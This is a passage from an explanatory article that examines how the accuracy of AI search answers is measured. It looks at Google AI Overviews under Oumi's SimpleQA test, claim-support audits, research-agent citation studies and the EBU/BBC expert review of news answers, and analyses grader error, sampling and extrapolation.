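That calculation assumes one usable overview for every question, but Oumi probably had fewer. It analysed an overview only if all its links pointed to specific passages and the software could find each of them. Oumi does not report how many overviews passed. According to the Times article, 5,380 sources were cited during the analysis, which would be 1.2 for each of 4,326 overviews. That seems low, since the Marley overview had three and the median in the study by Xu and colleagues was eight. Perhaps the 5,380 figure counts each distinct source once. If it counts every citation, and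 the overviews had eight each, Oumi analysed fewer than 700 of them and the margin is about 2.2 points. The improvement since October would still be larger than chance could easily explain.

The selection of overviews could also have shifted the result. Overviews with traceable links may be more accurate than the rest, in which case the 91% would overstate overall accuracy. Searching again whenever no overview appeared could have lowered the figure. Google says it shows overviews when it has high confidence in them, and repeated searches may have brought up some it would otherwise have withheld. Oumi did at least compare the two models on the same questions, using only those with usable overviews in both rounds.

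Comparisons within smaller parts of the sample are less reliable. The Times reported that overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time when they were wrong and 5% of the time when they were right. Even if all 4,326 overviews were usable, only about 390 were wrong, and the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Google may also write a new overview for each search, so the same question can get a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. This has little effect on an average over thousands of questions, but the 9% error rate could mean either that Google always fails on 9% of the questions or that it fails half the time on 18% of them. In the second case, searching twice would expose many of the errors. A tester has to ask every question several times to distinguish the two cases.

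### Two objections to the marking

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". In a fuller statement published by The Deep View, Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors", with questions unlike those that people search for. Google also cited the accuracy of its Gemini models, but the published quotations contain no error rate for AI Overviews.

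If applied as a general principle, the first complaint would also rule out Google's own tests. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade its benchmark of recall from memory and Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade its search benchmark. Comparing an answer with a key is also much easier than deciding from scratch whether it is true.

A reader can correct for a grader's mistakes if their frequency is known. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and f the share of right answers that it wrongly fails. Then:

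true error rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 2% of right ones. An observed error rate of 9% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.09 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 7.5%. Out of 1,000 overviews, 75 would be wrong, and the grader would catch about 71 of them. It would also fail about 19 of the 925 right ones, for a total of about 90 failed answers. If a more lenient grader caught only 80% of wrong answers and failed 0.5% of right ones, the true rate would be about 10.7%, higher than the observed 9%.

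Nobody outside Oumi can make this correction properly, because the company has not published s and f for the model that graded correctness. It says that a person checked a small sample of the judgements, but the only result it gives is for HallOumi, on 25 correct overviews. (Its account names the correctness grader as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another.) Even a published small check would leave f uncertain. If a person reviewed 100 right answers and found that the grader had marked two of them wrong, the real value of f could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2% and 7%. With s at 95%, the corrected error rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 9%, so the uncertainty about the grader would be several times larger than the sampling error.

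AI Overviews are also hard to grade. Haas and colleagues found that the replies SimpleQA's grader marked inconsistently included long answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and statements that the information didn't exist. The Yo-Yo Ma overview is close to the last kind. Under their revised instructions, a flat denial of a true fact is incorrect, while a reply that no information could be found counts as not attempted. "No record of his induction" could be graded either way. Oumi published only the share of correct answers, so the remaining 9% may include a few overviews that declined to answer.

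The complaint about the benchmark is stronger. OpenAI estimates that 3% of the questions are faulty, or about 130 of the 4,326. At an error rate of 9%, those questions could account for a third of the apparent errors.

Most of the bias probably runs against Google, because an overview that answered a faulty question correctly would often have been marked wrong. Some faults would have helped Google, such as when the answer key and the overview both repeated an error from the same web page. If all the faulty questions counted against Google, the error rate on the sound questions would be about 6%. Applying the illustrative grader correction too would lower it to about 4.5%.

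The true share of faulty questions may be higher than 3%. At one stage of their clean-up, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the answer was ambiguous or they could not reconcile the sources. That rate is too high for the full set, because they had already kept the questions that models most often got wrong, and a faulty answer key makes a question look hard by marking correct answers as wrong.

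Oumi replied that each Gemini model's score on SimpleQA is within about three points of its score on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned version. This doesn't answer the complaint, because those scores come from models working without search and their closeness is partly a coincidence. Regrading the overviews on just the cleaned questions, about a quarter of the original set, with the corrected answers would answer it.

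The finding that AI Overviews improved holds despite faults in the answer key. The same questions were faulty in both rounds, so roughly the same number of correct answers would have been marked wrong each time. If this added three percentage points to each measured error rate, the real rate fell from about 12% to about 6%, a larger proportional drop than the measured one from 15% to 9%.

### Where the 28% comes from

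The Times also reported that Gemini 3 produced incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own analysis, and it described Google's results as similar to Oumi's. The 28% figure comes from a different test than Oumi's, but a reader could reasonably conclude that Google had admitted to an error rate three times as high.

The article doesn't name the benchmark, but it is almost certainly SimpleQA Verified. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* and Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) both give Gemini 3 Pro a score of 72.1% on it, which leaves 27.9% of questions not answered correctly. The benchmark tests what a model can recall without web search. Google told the Times that AI Overviews, which draw on search results, were more accurate than Gemini alone.

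The 27.9% also includes any questions that the model declined, so calling all of it "incorrect" slightly overstates the errors. *The FACTS Leaderboard* records that Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% of the questions on Google's other test of recall. The research group Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified itself, found that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. If Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly, about 26 of the 28 percentage points were wrong answers.

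The same subtraction would greatly overstate the error rate of a more cautious model. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions in Epoch AI's runs, so refusals made up nearly all of its failures to answer correctly. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to guess, which cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1% among the models it tested again. Its newer scores are better for comparing models' knowledge, but they can't be used to judge whether a model would decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

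Search probably explains most of the gap between 28% and 9%, but the question sets differ, and the models may differ too. According to The Decoder, AI Overviews were probably running a less capable "Flash" version of Gemini 3 during Oumi's test. The Decoder also cites Artificial Analysis's finding that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the fall can't be subtracted from the 28% or the 9%.

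FACTS Search, a test published by Google in which models can use a web search tool, is a closer comparison. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly and declined 4.4%, so it was wrong on 11.8%. The questions are harder than SimpleQA's (one asks for the sum of three boxers' birth years), and the search engine was Brave's instead of Google's. Still, the score suggests that Gemini 3 with search could be wrong about one time in ten on difficult questions, which makes Oumi's result unsurprising.

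### From 9% to errors per hour

The claim of "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour comes from multiplying the error rate by all of Google's searches, so it holds only if every search produces an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. TechSpot rounded the error rate to one in ten and got 57 million.

On the trending US queries that Xu and colleagues collected in spring 2026, 13.7% did. At that rate Google shows about 78 million overviews an hour, and 9% of those is about 7 million. Other estimates of how often overviews appear give very different totals:

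| Basis | Searches with an overview | Wrong overviews an hour, at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Every search | 100% | 51 million |
| English queries from Milan, June–July 2026 | 97.0% | 50 million |
| Fixed set of queries, US, 2025 | 67% | 34 million |
| Implied by a press estimate, 2026 | about 50% | 26 million |
| Trending US queries, 2026, repeats removed | 16.0% | 8 million |
| Trending US queries, 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million |

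The 97.0% figure comes from *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, for which Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) used 499 English queries from an older collection of real Bing searches. About two thirds of these queries were on general knowledge. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the US share rose from 42% to 67%. The press estimate comes from *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, in which Chandler (2026) wrote of up to 225 billion false summaries a year. At a 9% error rate, that would mean an overview appeared on half of all searches.

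Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of queries. In 2025, in the seven countries that already had AI Overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues got an overview for 74% of questions, 45% of statements and 15% of searches aimed at reaching a particular website. Among the trending queries, overviews appeared for 3.4% of those with two words and 58.1% of those with six or more. A sample full of general-knowledge questions will therefore give a higher figure than one full of team names and celebrities.

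None of these samples represents Google's traffic as a whole. The 13.7% comes from trending searches, half of them about sport, and could well be too low. The five trillion searches are worldwide, but how often overviews appear varies by country. In 2025 Aral and colleagues got them for 7.4% of queries in Iceland and none in France. The 7 million figure shows how much the Times's total depends on an unstated assumption, but it is not a reliable estimate of the real number.

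The other figure in the calculation, the 9% error rate, is no more reliable. Google's third objection, that people don't search for questions like SimpleQA's, is correct. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because models got them wrong. Many real searches are easier, and for those 9% is probably too high.

But real searches can also fail in ways that SimpleQA doesn't test. It has no questions about recent events, because its answers must not change over time. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, in an overview directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about the mystery surrounding it.

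It doesn't test deliberate manipulation either. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later Google repeated the ranking. Google told the Times that most examples of this kind come from searches people wouldn't actually make. That is a fair objection to the hot-dog example, but the question about Hulk Hogan was an ordinary search.

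The error rate on real searches could be lower or higher than 9%. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, a 2% error rate gives about 1.6 million wrong answers an hour and a 20% rate gives about 16 million. The total also depends on which questions the overviews get wrong. Each question counts once in SimpleQA, but a wrong overview on a question that a million people ask adds a million wrong answers to the total.

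To replace these guesses, Google would have to grade the answers to a random sample of searches from its own logs. If it also recorded which of those searches produced an overview, it could estimate both how often overviews appear and how often they are wrong.

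## Checking answers against the pages they cite

Outsiders can compare an AI answer with the pages it links to, even though they can't sample Google's search logs. They don't need an answer key, so they can do this for any query, including one about yesterday's news. The comparison shows whether the pages support the answer, but not whether the answer is true. Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 AI Overviews this way and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

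### From a trending search to a list of claims

Every day for 40 days, their software copied the trending US searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and typed each one into Google, using a browser with no history or cookies. If an overview appeared, the software clicked "Show more", because Google hides the end of long overviews, and saved the full text with its links. It then downloaded the linked pages, except those on social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube.

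A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into atomic claims. It had to write specific, checkable statements that made sense on their own, replacing "he" or "the event" with a name. It left out advice, opinions and vague predictions. For example, it split an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft into 13 claims about the dates, the venues, the start time of each round and the channels. The overview listed ESPN first among the channels, but none of the claims covers it.

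The model often left facts out when it listed the claims in an overview. Two people compared its lists with the original text for 100 overviews. They faulted only 24 of the 1,379 listed claims, and none of the 24 added information that wasn't in the overview. They also found 273 facts that the model had left out, so it captured about 83% of the facts. If the missing facts are supported about as often as the listed ones, including them would barely change the share of claims that are unsupported. But the reported share of overviews with no unsupported claims is probably too high, because some of those overviews may contain an unsupported fact that the model left out.

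### Five labels and how people checked them

The same model then compared each claim with the text of every page the software had downloaded for that overview, and gave it one of five labels. Its prompt explained the labels with these examples:

| Label | Claim | Content of the cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| *Clear* | The Tesla Model 3 starts at $38,990 in the US. | The same base price |
| *Vague* | The iPhone 16 has an improved camera system. | Several hardware upgrades, with no mention of the camera |
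| *Ambiguous* | The event will be held in New Orleans. | New Orleans on one page, New Jersey on another |
| *Incorrect* | Python 4.0 was released in January 2026. | No current plans for a Python 4.0 |
| *Omitted* | The restaurant offers free parking. | Opening days and type of food |

The earlier examples about the Oscars, *Good Grief*, Artemis II and Coachella came from real overviews, as did a *Clear* claim that Ryan Coogler had won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*.

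Two of the rules are lenient. Under the first, *Vague* claims count as supported. They made up 4.4% of the total, so rejecting them would raise the unsupported rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. Under the second, a claim passes if any of the cited pages supports it, even if Google linked a different page beside it. A reader who clicks the nearest link may not find the fact, even though it is on one of the other seven pages.

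To test the model's labels, two people relabelled 100 claims, 20 from each of the categories *Clear*, *Vague*, *Ambiguous*, *Incorrect* and *Omitted*. Their labels matched the model's on 98 claims. The model's labels for the other two, one *Clear* and one *Vague*, were too generous.

The 98% offers limited reassurance because both errors were among the 40 passing claims checked, an error rate of 5%. Since 89% of all claims passed, the unsupported rate would be about 15.5% if 5% of the passing claims were really unsupported. The paper doesn't give the correct labels for the two claims, and if both should have been *Vague* or better, the rate would stay at 11.0%. With only 40 checked, however, as many as 17% of passing claims could plausibly have the wrong label, which could raise the unsupported rate to 26%. Checking 400 passing claims would have reduced this uncertainty to about two points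 either way.

It is also unclear how thoroughly people checked the *Omitted* labels. Confirming that a fact is absent means reading all the cited pages. But according to the paper, people worked from the pages the model had matched to each claim, and the model was instructed to match no pages to an omitted claim.

Another audit supports the suspicion that this grader is lenient. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a YouTube video. They asked three models to compare each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5% of claims, depending on the subject, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of the same claims, mostly for overstating what was in the video. The choice of grader can therefore double or triple the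 measured rate of unsupported claims. On 102 claims that a person also labelled, Grok accepted 14 that the person rejected and rejected 6 that the person accepted.

### What the Washington University study found

The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The contradicted claims are fewer but more troubling, because a reader who sees only the overview can't detect them. Many readers read only the overview. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment which found that overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

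Of the overviews, 58.1% contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support. Oumi, using a different method, found a similar rate of 56% among correct overviews. In the median overview, the cited pages supported 93.3% of the claims. They supported fewer than half of the claims in 205 overviews and none in 64.

Support was highest in health (94.8%), politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%). Excluding weather, which had a measurement problem, it was lowest in jobs and education (76.9%). Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements to subjects where errors can do serious harm. That is plausible, but the health figure comes from at most 74 overviews, so its lead over politics could easily be chance. The difference between health and the overall rate of 89.0% is probably real. Even at 94.8% support, about half of health overviews with thirteen claims would contain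 at least one unsupported claim if errors were independent.

### Why so many overviews had no unsupported claim

Errors were not independent, and this study makes it possible to measure by how much. If each of an average overview's 13 claims had an 11.0% chance of being unsupported, regardless of the others, the share of overviews with support for everything would be:

(1 − 0.110)^13 = 22%

The actual share of fully supported overviews was 41.9%, nearly twice the calculated share. Part of the difference arises because the calculation assumes every overview has the average number of claims, when some had only a few and one had 64. Short overviews are much more likely to be fully supported, and they raise the overall share by more than long ones lower it. Suppose that half the overviews had 5 claims and half had 21, which still averages 13. Then 56% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones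 would be fully supported, or about 32% overall. The real lengths probably varied less than this, since the median of 12 is close to the average, so length alone is unlikely to explain even half of the gap.

Clustering must account for most of the rest. The 10,816 unsupported claims fell in 4,350 overviews, an average of about 2.5 each. If errors were independent and overviews were equally long, about 5,800 overviews would have had at least one. The worst overviews are even stronger evidence of clustering. With independent errors, about one twelve-claim overview in 10,000 would have fewer than half its claims supported, so a sample of this size should contain at most one. Xu and colleagues found 205, though some may have been very short overviews in which one or two unsupported claims were enough.

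One misread page can produce such a cluster, but the test itself probably causes some of them. When the software skipped a YouTube video, an overview based mainly on that video could have five claims marked unsupported at once.

The formula for independent errors predicts that 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim, 20 points more than the real figure. To match the real figure, the formula would need about 7.5 claims per overview instead of 13. A tester who has only a claim-level rate could scale the number of claims by that ratio as a rough correction for AI Overviews, but the ratio may not hold for other products or much lower error rates.

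### How far the 11.0% could move

The largest problem is that the software skipped social media and video pages, which made up about 14% of all links. Of the claims that the pages it did read contradicted or didn't mention, 5,658 were in overviews with at least one link to a skipped page. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the skipped pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

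The rate couldn't fall that far under the study's own rules, however. About 1,430 of those claims contradicted a page that the software did read. If an Instagram post supported one of them, the sources would disagree and the label would change from *Incorrect* to *Ambiguous*, which still counts as unsupported. Only the *Omitted* claims could become supported, so the minimum rate is about 6.7%. The real rate is probably well above that, because if an overview cites one Instagram post and seven readable pages, the post is unlikely to be the source of every claim those pages omit.

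Weather searches caused a second problem. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support. For queries such as "weather today", Google took temperatures and wind speeds from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the software downloaded the linked forecast, often hours or days later. The same happened with school closures. Many of these claims were probably right when Google showed them. The climate category had only 128 overviews, though, and if those were of average length, leaving them out would lower the overall figure only from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

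The choice of queries is harder to correct for. All of them were trending in the United States, and trending subjects tend to have plenty of recent news coverage. A question about an obscure pension rule might have fewer good pages to draw on, or it might have one official page that answers it fully. Repetition matters less. Many queries trended on several days, but giving each distinct query equal weight changed the share of supported claims only from 89.0% to 89.1%.

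When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. Confirming or disputing a label later therefore requires copies of the overview and the pages it cited, saved at the time.

### Credible sources did not mean supported claims

Xu and colleagues gave websites a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. They found almost no correlation between the credibility of an overview's sources and the support for its claims (about 0.045, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

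The credibility of a cited page depends on the retrieval stage, while whether the page supports the answer depends on the writing stage. A model can therefore copy a joke accurately from an unreliable page or misstate a medical study from a credible one. Aral and colleagues recount a case, documented by the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, in which Google's AI results included the claim that women who had had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The study they referred to had found that risk in women who had decided against an abortion.

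There may also be a real connection between the credibility of the cited sites and the quality of the summaries that the data are too limited to show. Only about 60% of the links had a credibility score, and most of the scored sites were fairly credible, so there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. Summaries might well be worse if Google cited more pages full of errors and contradictions.

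Xu and colleagues found that the sites overviews cite are more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, while Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility sources in AI search than in traditional search. Xu and colleagues point out that Aral's team used broad categories instead of a continuous score, but differences in queries and dates are a likelier explanation for the disagreement, because overviews kept their advantage when Xu's team switched to factuality ratings from the same database. Whichever finding is right, the near-zero correlation suggests that better sources alone would not remove many unsupported claims.

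### Asking AI tools to find the source

A widely quoted test from early 2025 works in the opposite direction, from a text to its source. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results of an ordinary Google search. According to the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

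These error rates are shares of all queries, so declining to answer lowers them. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT never declined, got 134 of 200 queries wrong and expressed doubt in only 15 replies. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

Broken links were a large part of the problem. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. It sometimes named the right article but invented its URL, so its 94% error rate probably includes answers that were only partly wrong.

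Aral and colleagues say AI search engines cite "incorrect news sources 60% of the time", which makes the Tow Center's result sound like a rate for ordinary use. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and the Tow Center itself warns that its design may not reflect typical behaviour. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, although the tools should then have declined to answer. The test shows that the tools of early 2025 often invented a source when they couldn't find one, but it didn't measure how often a linked page fails to support a claim.

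### Medical answers and research reports

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. Most audits deal with the first two.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited sources exist. Across ten models and research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report), between 5% and 18% of the web addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that the archive missed. Dead links are fairly easy to fix, because a program can test them before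 the user sees the answer. With a tool for this, three models reduced confirmed dead links to below 1%.

Checking whether the cited sources support an answer takes more work. SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline from Stanford University, does this for medical answers. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an earlier version that generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each model's answer into statements and compares every statement with the sources given. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports SourceCheckup results for seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not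 fully supported.

Aral and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both misreport this study. They give the 50% to 90% figure as a share of statements, but it is a share of whole answers. For GPT-4o, this mistake would raise the reported share of unsupported statements from 30% to nearly 50%. A careful grader would mark their claim as unsupported, even though it cites a real paper in a respected journal.

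Research agents do even worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the linked page supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that cited it. Letting the agents search more by raising the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls lowered the share of supported statements from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

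Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. The scoring rules may also contribute. A link at the end of a passage counts as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a sentence with two links is compared with each page separately. If longer searches produce longer passages with more links, more sentences will be marked as unsupported because they are checked against pages that were never meant to support them on their own. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread, with citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems.

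The audits that split answers into claims or sentences look like this side by side:

| Audit | Answers | Pages that could support a claim | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 11.0% |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 2.5 Pro answers citing YouTube | The one cited video | 3.7–18.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search, on medical questions | The sources given in the answer | about 30% |
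| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 leading models | Each linked page separately | 23–61% |

The rates can't be used to rank the products because the questions, graders and answer lengths differ. The highest rates also come from the strictest rule, which requires each linked page to support the sentence by itself.

Audits of this kind date back to at least 2023. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite one from that year by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements from generative search engines. The closest figure for AI Overviews in 2026 is the 84.6% of claims labelled *Clear*, but the two audits covered different products and used different queries and graders.

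### Unsupported but true, supported but false

Many claims that the cited pages don't support are still true, because the model got them from a source it didn't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with records of the pages each search returned. They also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts on the companies' models. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were unsupported by the cited pages but supported by other pages the search had returned. A tester who sees only the finished answer would label all of these claims unsupported.

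A further 15% to 20% or more of claims had no support on any page from the search, and the models may have recalled them from training. These claims were less reliable. When a model rated the factuality of ChatGPT's claims on a five-point scale, those supported by the link beside them averaged 3.47, those supported only by an uncited page averaged 3.33, and those with no support averaged 2.84. This suggests that claims with no supporting page call for more caution, but that claims supported only by an uncited page are almost as reliable as properly cited ones.

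A false claim that accurately repeats a cited page, like the advice to eat rocks, would be labeled *Clear* unless another cited page disagreed, in which case it would be labeled *Ambiguous*. An overview that cites only a bad source would therefore get a better result than one that also cites a good source.

Errors like these could easily outnumber the contradictions that a support test detects. The cited pages supported about 89% of the claims in the overviews. If the pages were wrong about just 3% of those claims, that would add 2.7 false claims per hundred, as many as the test labelled *Incorrect*. Finding them takes a grader who knows the subject or has better sources than the answer cites.

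## Expert review of answers about news and health

In an expert review, journalists, doctors or specialist charities read whole answers and mark them against written criteria. This is slow, so samples are usually small, and two reviewers may grade the same answer differently. But an expert can spot a misleading answer even when every sentence in it has a source.

The best-known review is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC and published in October 2025. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers to the questions that all the broadcasters asked.

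### What automatic marking misses

When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the cited source, researchers recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The share is therefore 86%, not the roughly 11% that ChatGPT's answer implies. A lenient grader might pass the claim because both numbers appear in the source, but it leaves the reader with nearly the opposite impression.

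AI assistants can also present an opinion as fact or attribute it to the wrong source. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but this was the view of a politician, Alexandr Vondra, in the interview used as the source. Gemini's answer to Sweden's SVT said that critics of Viktor Orbán, "including SVT", believed he had undermined democratic institutions, although SVT had only reported the criticism.

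Omissions are even harder to catch automatically because there is no false sentence to find, as with the winter ban on dogs in the ferry example. When Italy's Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the Bayesian, a sunken superyacht, the answer said nothing false but left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had badly delayed the work.

Answers about rules that differ by region need a reviewer who knows the local rules. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the UK fact-checking charity's test of chatbots, describes several chatbots that presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. When the consumer group Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. That answer could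 easily pass a support test, because the American pages may well say this, but it would give a British buyer the wrong rule.

### Choosing the questions and grading the answers

The EBU team started with questions that audiences had typed into search engines and kept 30 that most of the broadcasters had covered. Unlike SimpleQA's writers, the team didn't select questions for difficulty. Because it had to coordinate 22 broadcasters, it settled the questions well in advance, which left out most developing stories.

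The results varied greatly between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The same assistants would have had a much lower average rate of problems if more of the questions had been like the World Cup one.

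Two other choices made the test unlike ordinary use. Every prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants treated their work. Many of the broadcasters also normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted those blocks during the test, so the assistants could read some pages that they couldn't have read for an ordinary user.

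The journalists graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context and editorialisation. Editorialisation meant adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. They rated each criterion as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An accuracy problem was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The results depend heavily on whether minor problems count. In the study's published counts, 17% of answers had significant factual inaccuracies and another 31% had minor ones, for a total of 48%. Across all the criteria, 45% of answers had a significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind.

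The grades also don't measure harm. In late May 2025, a ChatGPT answer to Finland's Yle named Francis as the current pope, five weeks after his death. A Perplexity answer to Czech Radio stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Both errors could materially mislead a reader, but only the second is likely to affect a decision about having a child. A review meant to protect users would need a second grade for the harm someone could suffer by acting on the answer.

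### Why 45% is not a hallucination rate

News reports often treat the 45% as the share of answers that were false or invented. The breakdown by assistant shows why it can't be:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

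The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out misquotations. Including them raises the overall figure to 20%, the study's headline rate for major accuracy problems, and puts all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

Gemini had by far the worst total, but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. That lead is small and could reflect how strict particular reviewers were. Still, these figures are no evidence that Gemini gave more false information than its rivals.

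Most of Gemini's problems were with sources. It linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to Radio France" beside a link to a different publisher. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. The EBU team suspects that Gemini was responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's work. If so, people who don't name a broadcaster would see fewer of these claims. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

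An answer could therefore count towards the 45% because it had no links or too little context, even if every statement in it was true. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate but leaves out minor inaccuracies. Counting every factual inaccuracy gives the 48% calculated above, which is close to 45% only by coincidence.

The 45% figure also does not apply to AI Overviews. The team considered including them but found that Google often showed none for current news questions, including most of the 30 questions in the study.

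### Whether another journalist would agree

The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster assessed about 120 answers to the shared questions. If the true rate of significant problems had been 45% everywhere and results had varied only by chance, nearly all the broadcasters' figures would have fallen between 36% and 54%.

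The assistants may be worse in some languages, but some newsrooms may also be stricter than others. The study can't separate the two explanations because each broadcaster's journalists marked only the answers their own organisation had collected. Three of the broadcasters worked in German and four in English. If those sharing a language had marked some of each other's answers, the differences between their marks would have shown how much the results depended on the reviewers.

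The usual way to measure this is to give two reviewers the same answers and compare their grades. The raw percentage of matching grades can be misleading, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two journalists each flag 45 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.505, so kappa is about 0.60, which most researchers would consider moderate. Now suppose they each flag 6 answers for presenting opinion as fact and agree on 90 of the 100, which means they flagged only one answer in common. Chance agreement is about 0.887, so kappa is about 0.11.

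The EBU methodology gives no figure of this kind. To keep the grading consistent, the central team provided written and video briefings, definitions and examples of each grade. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, and the central team did a further check. This procedure is good at removing false alarms but less likely to find significant problems that the journalists missed, so the 45% could be too low if they missed many.

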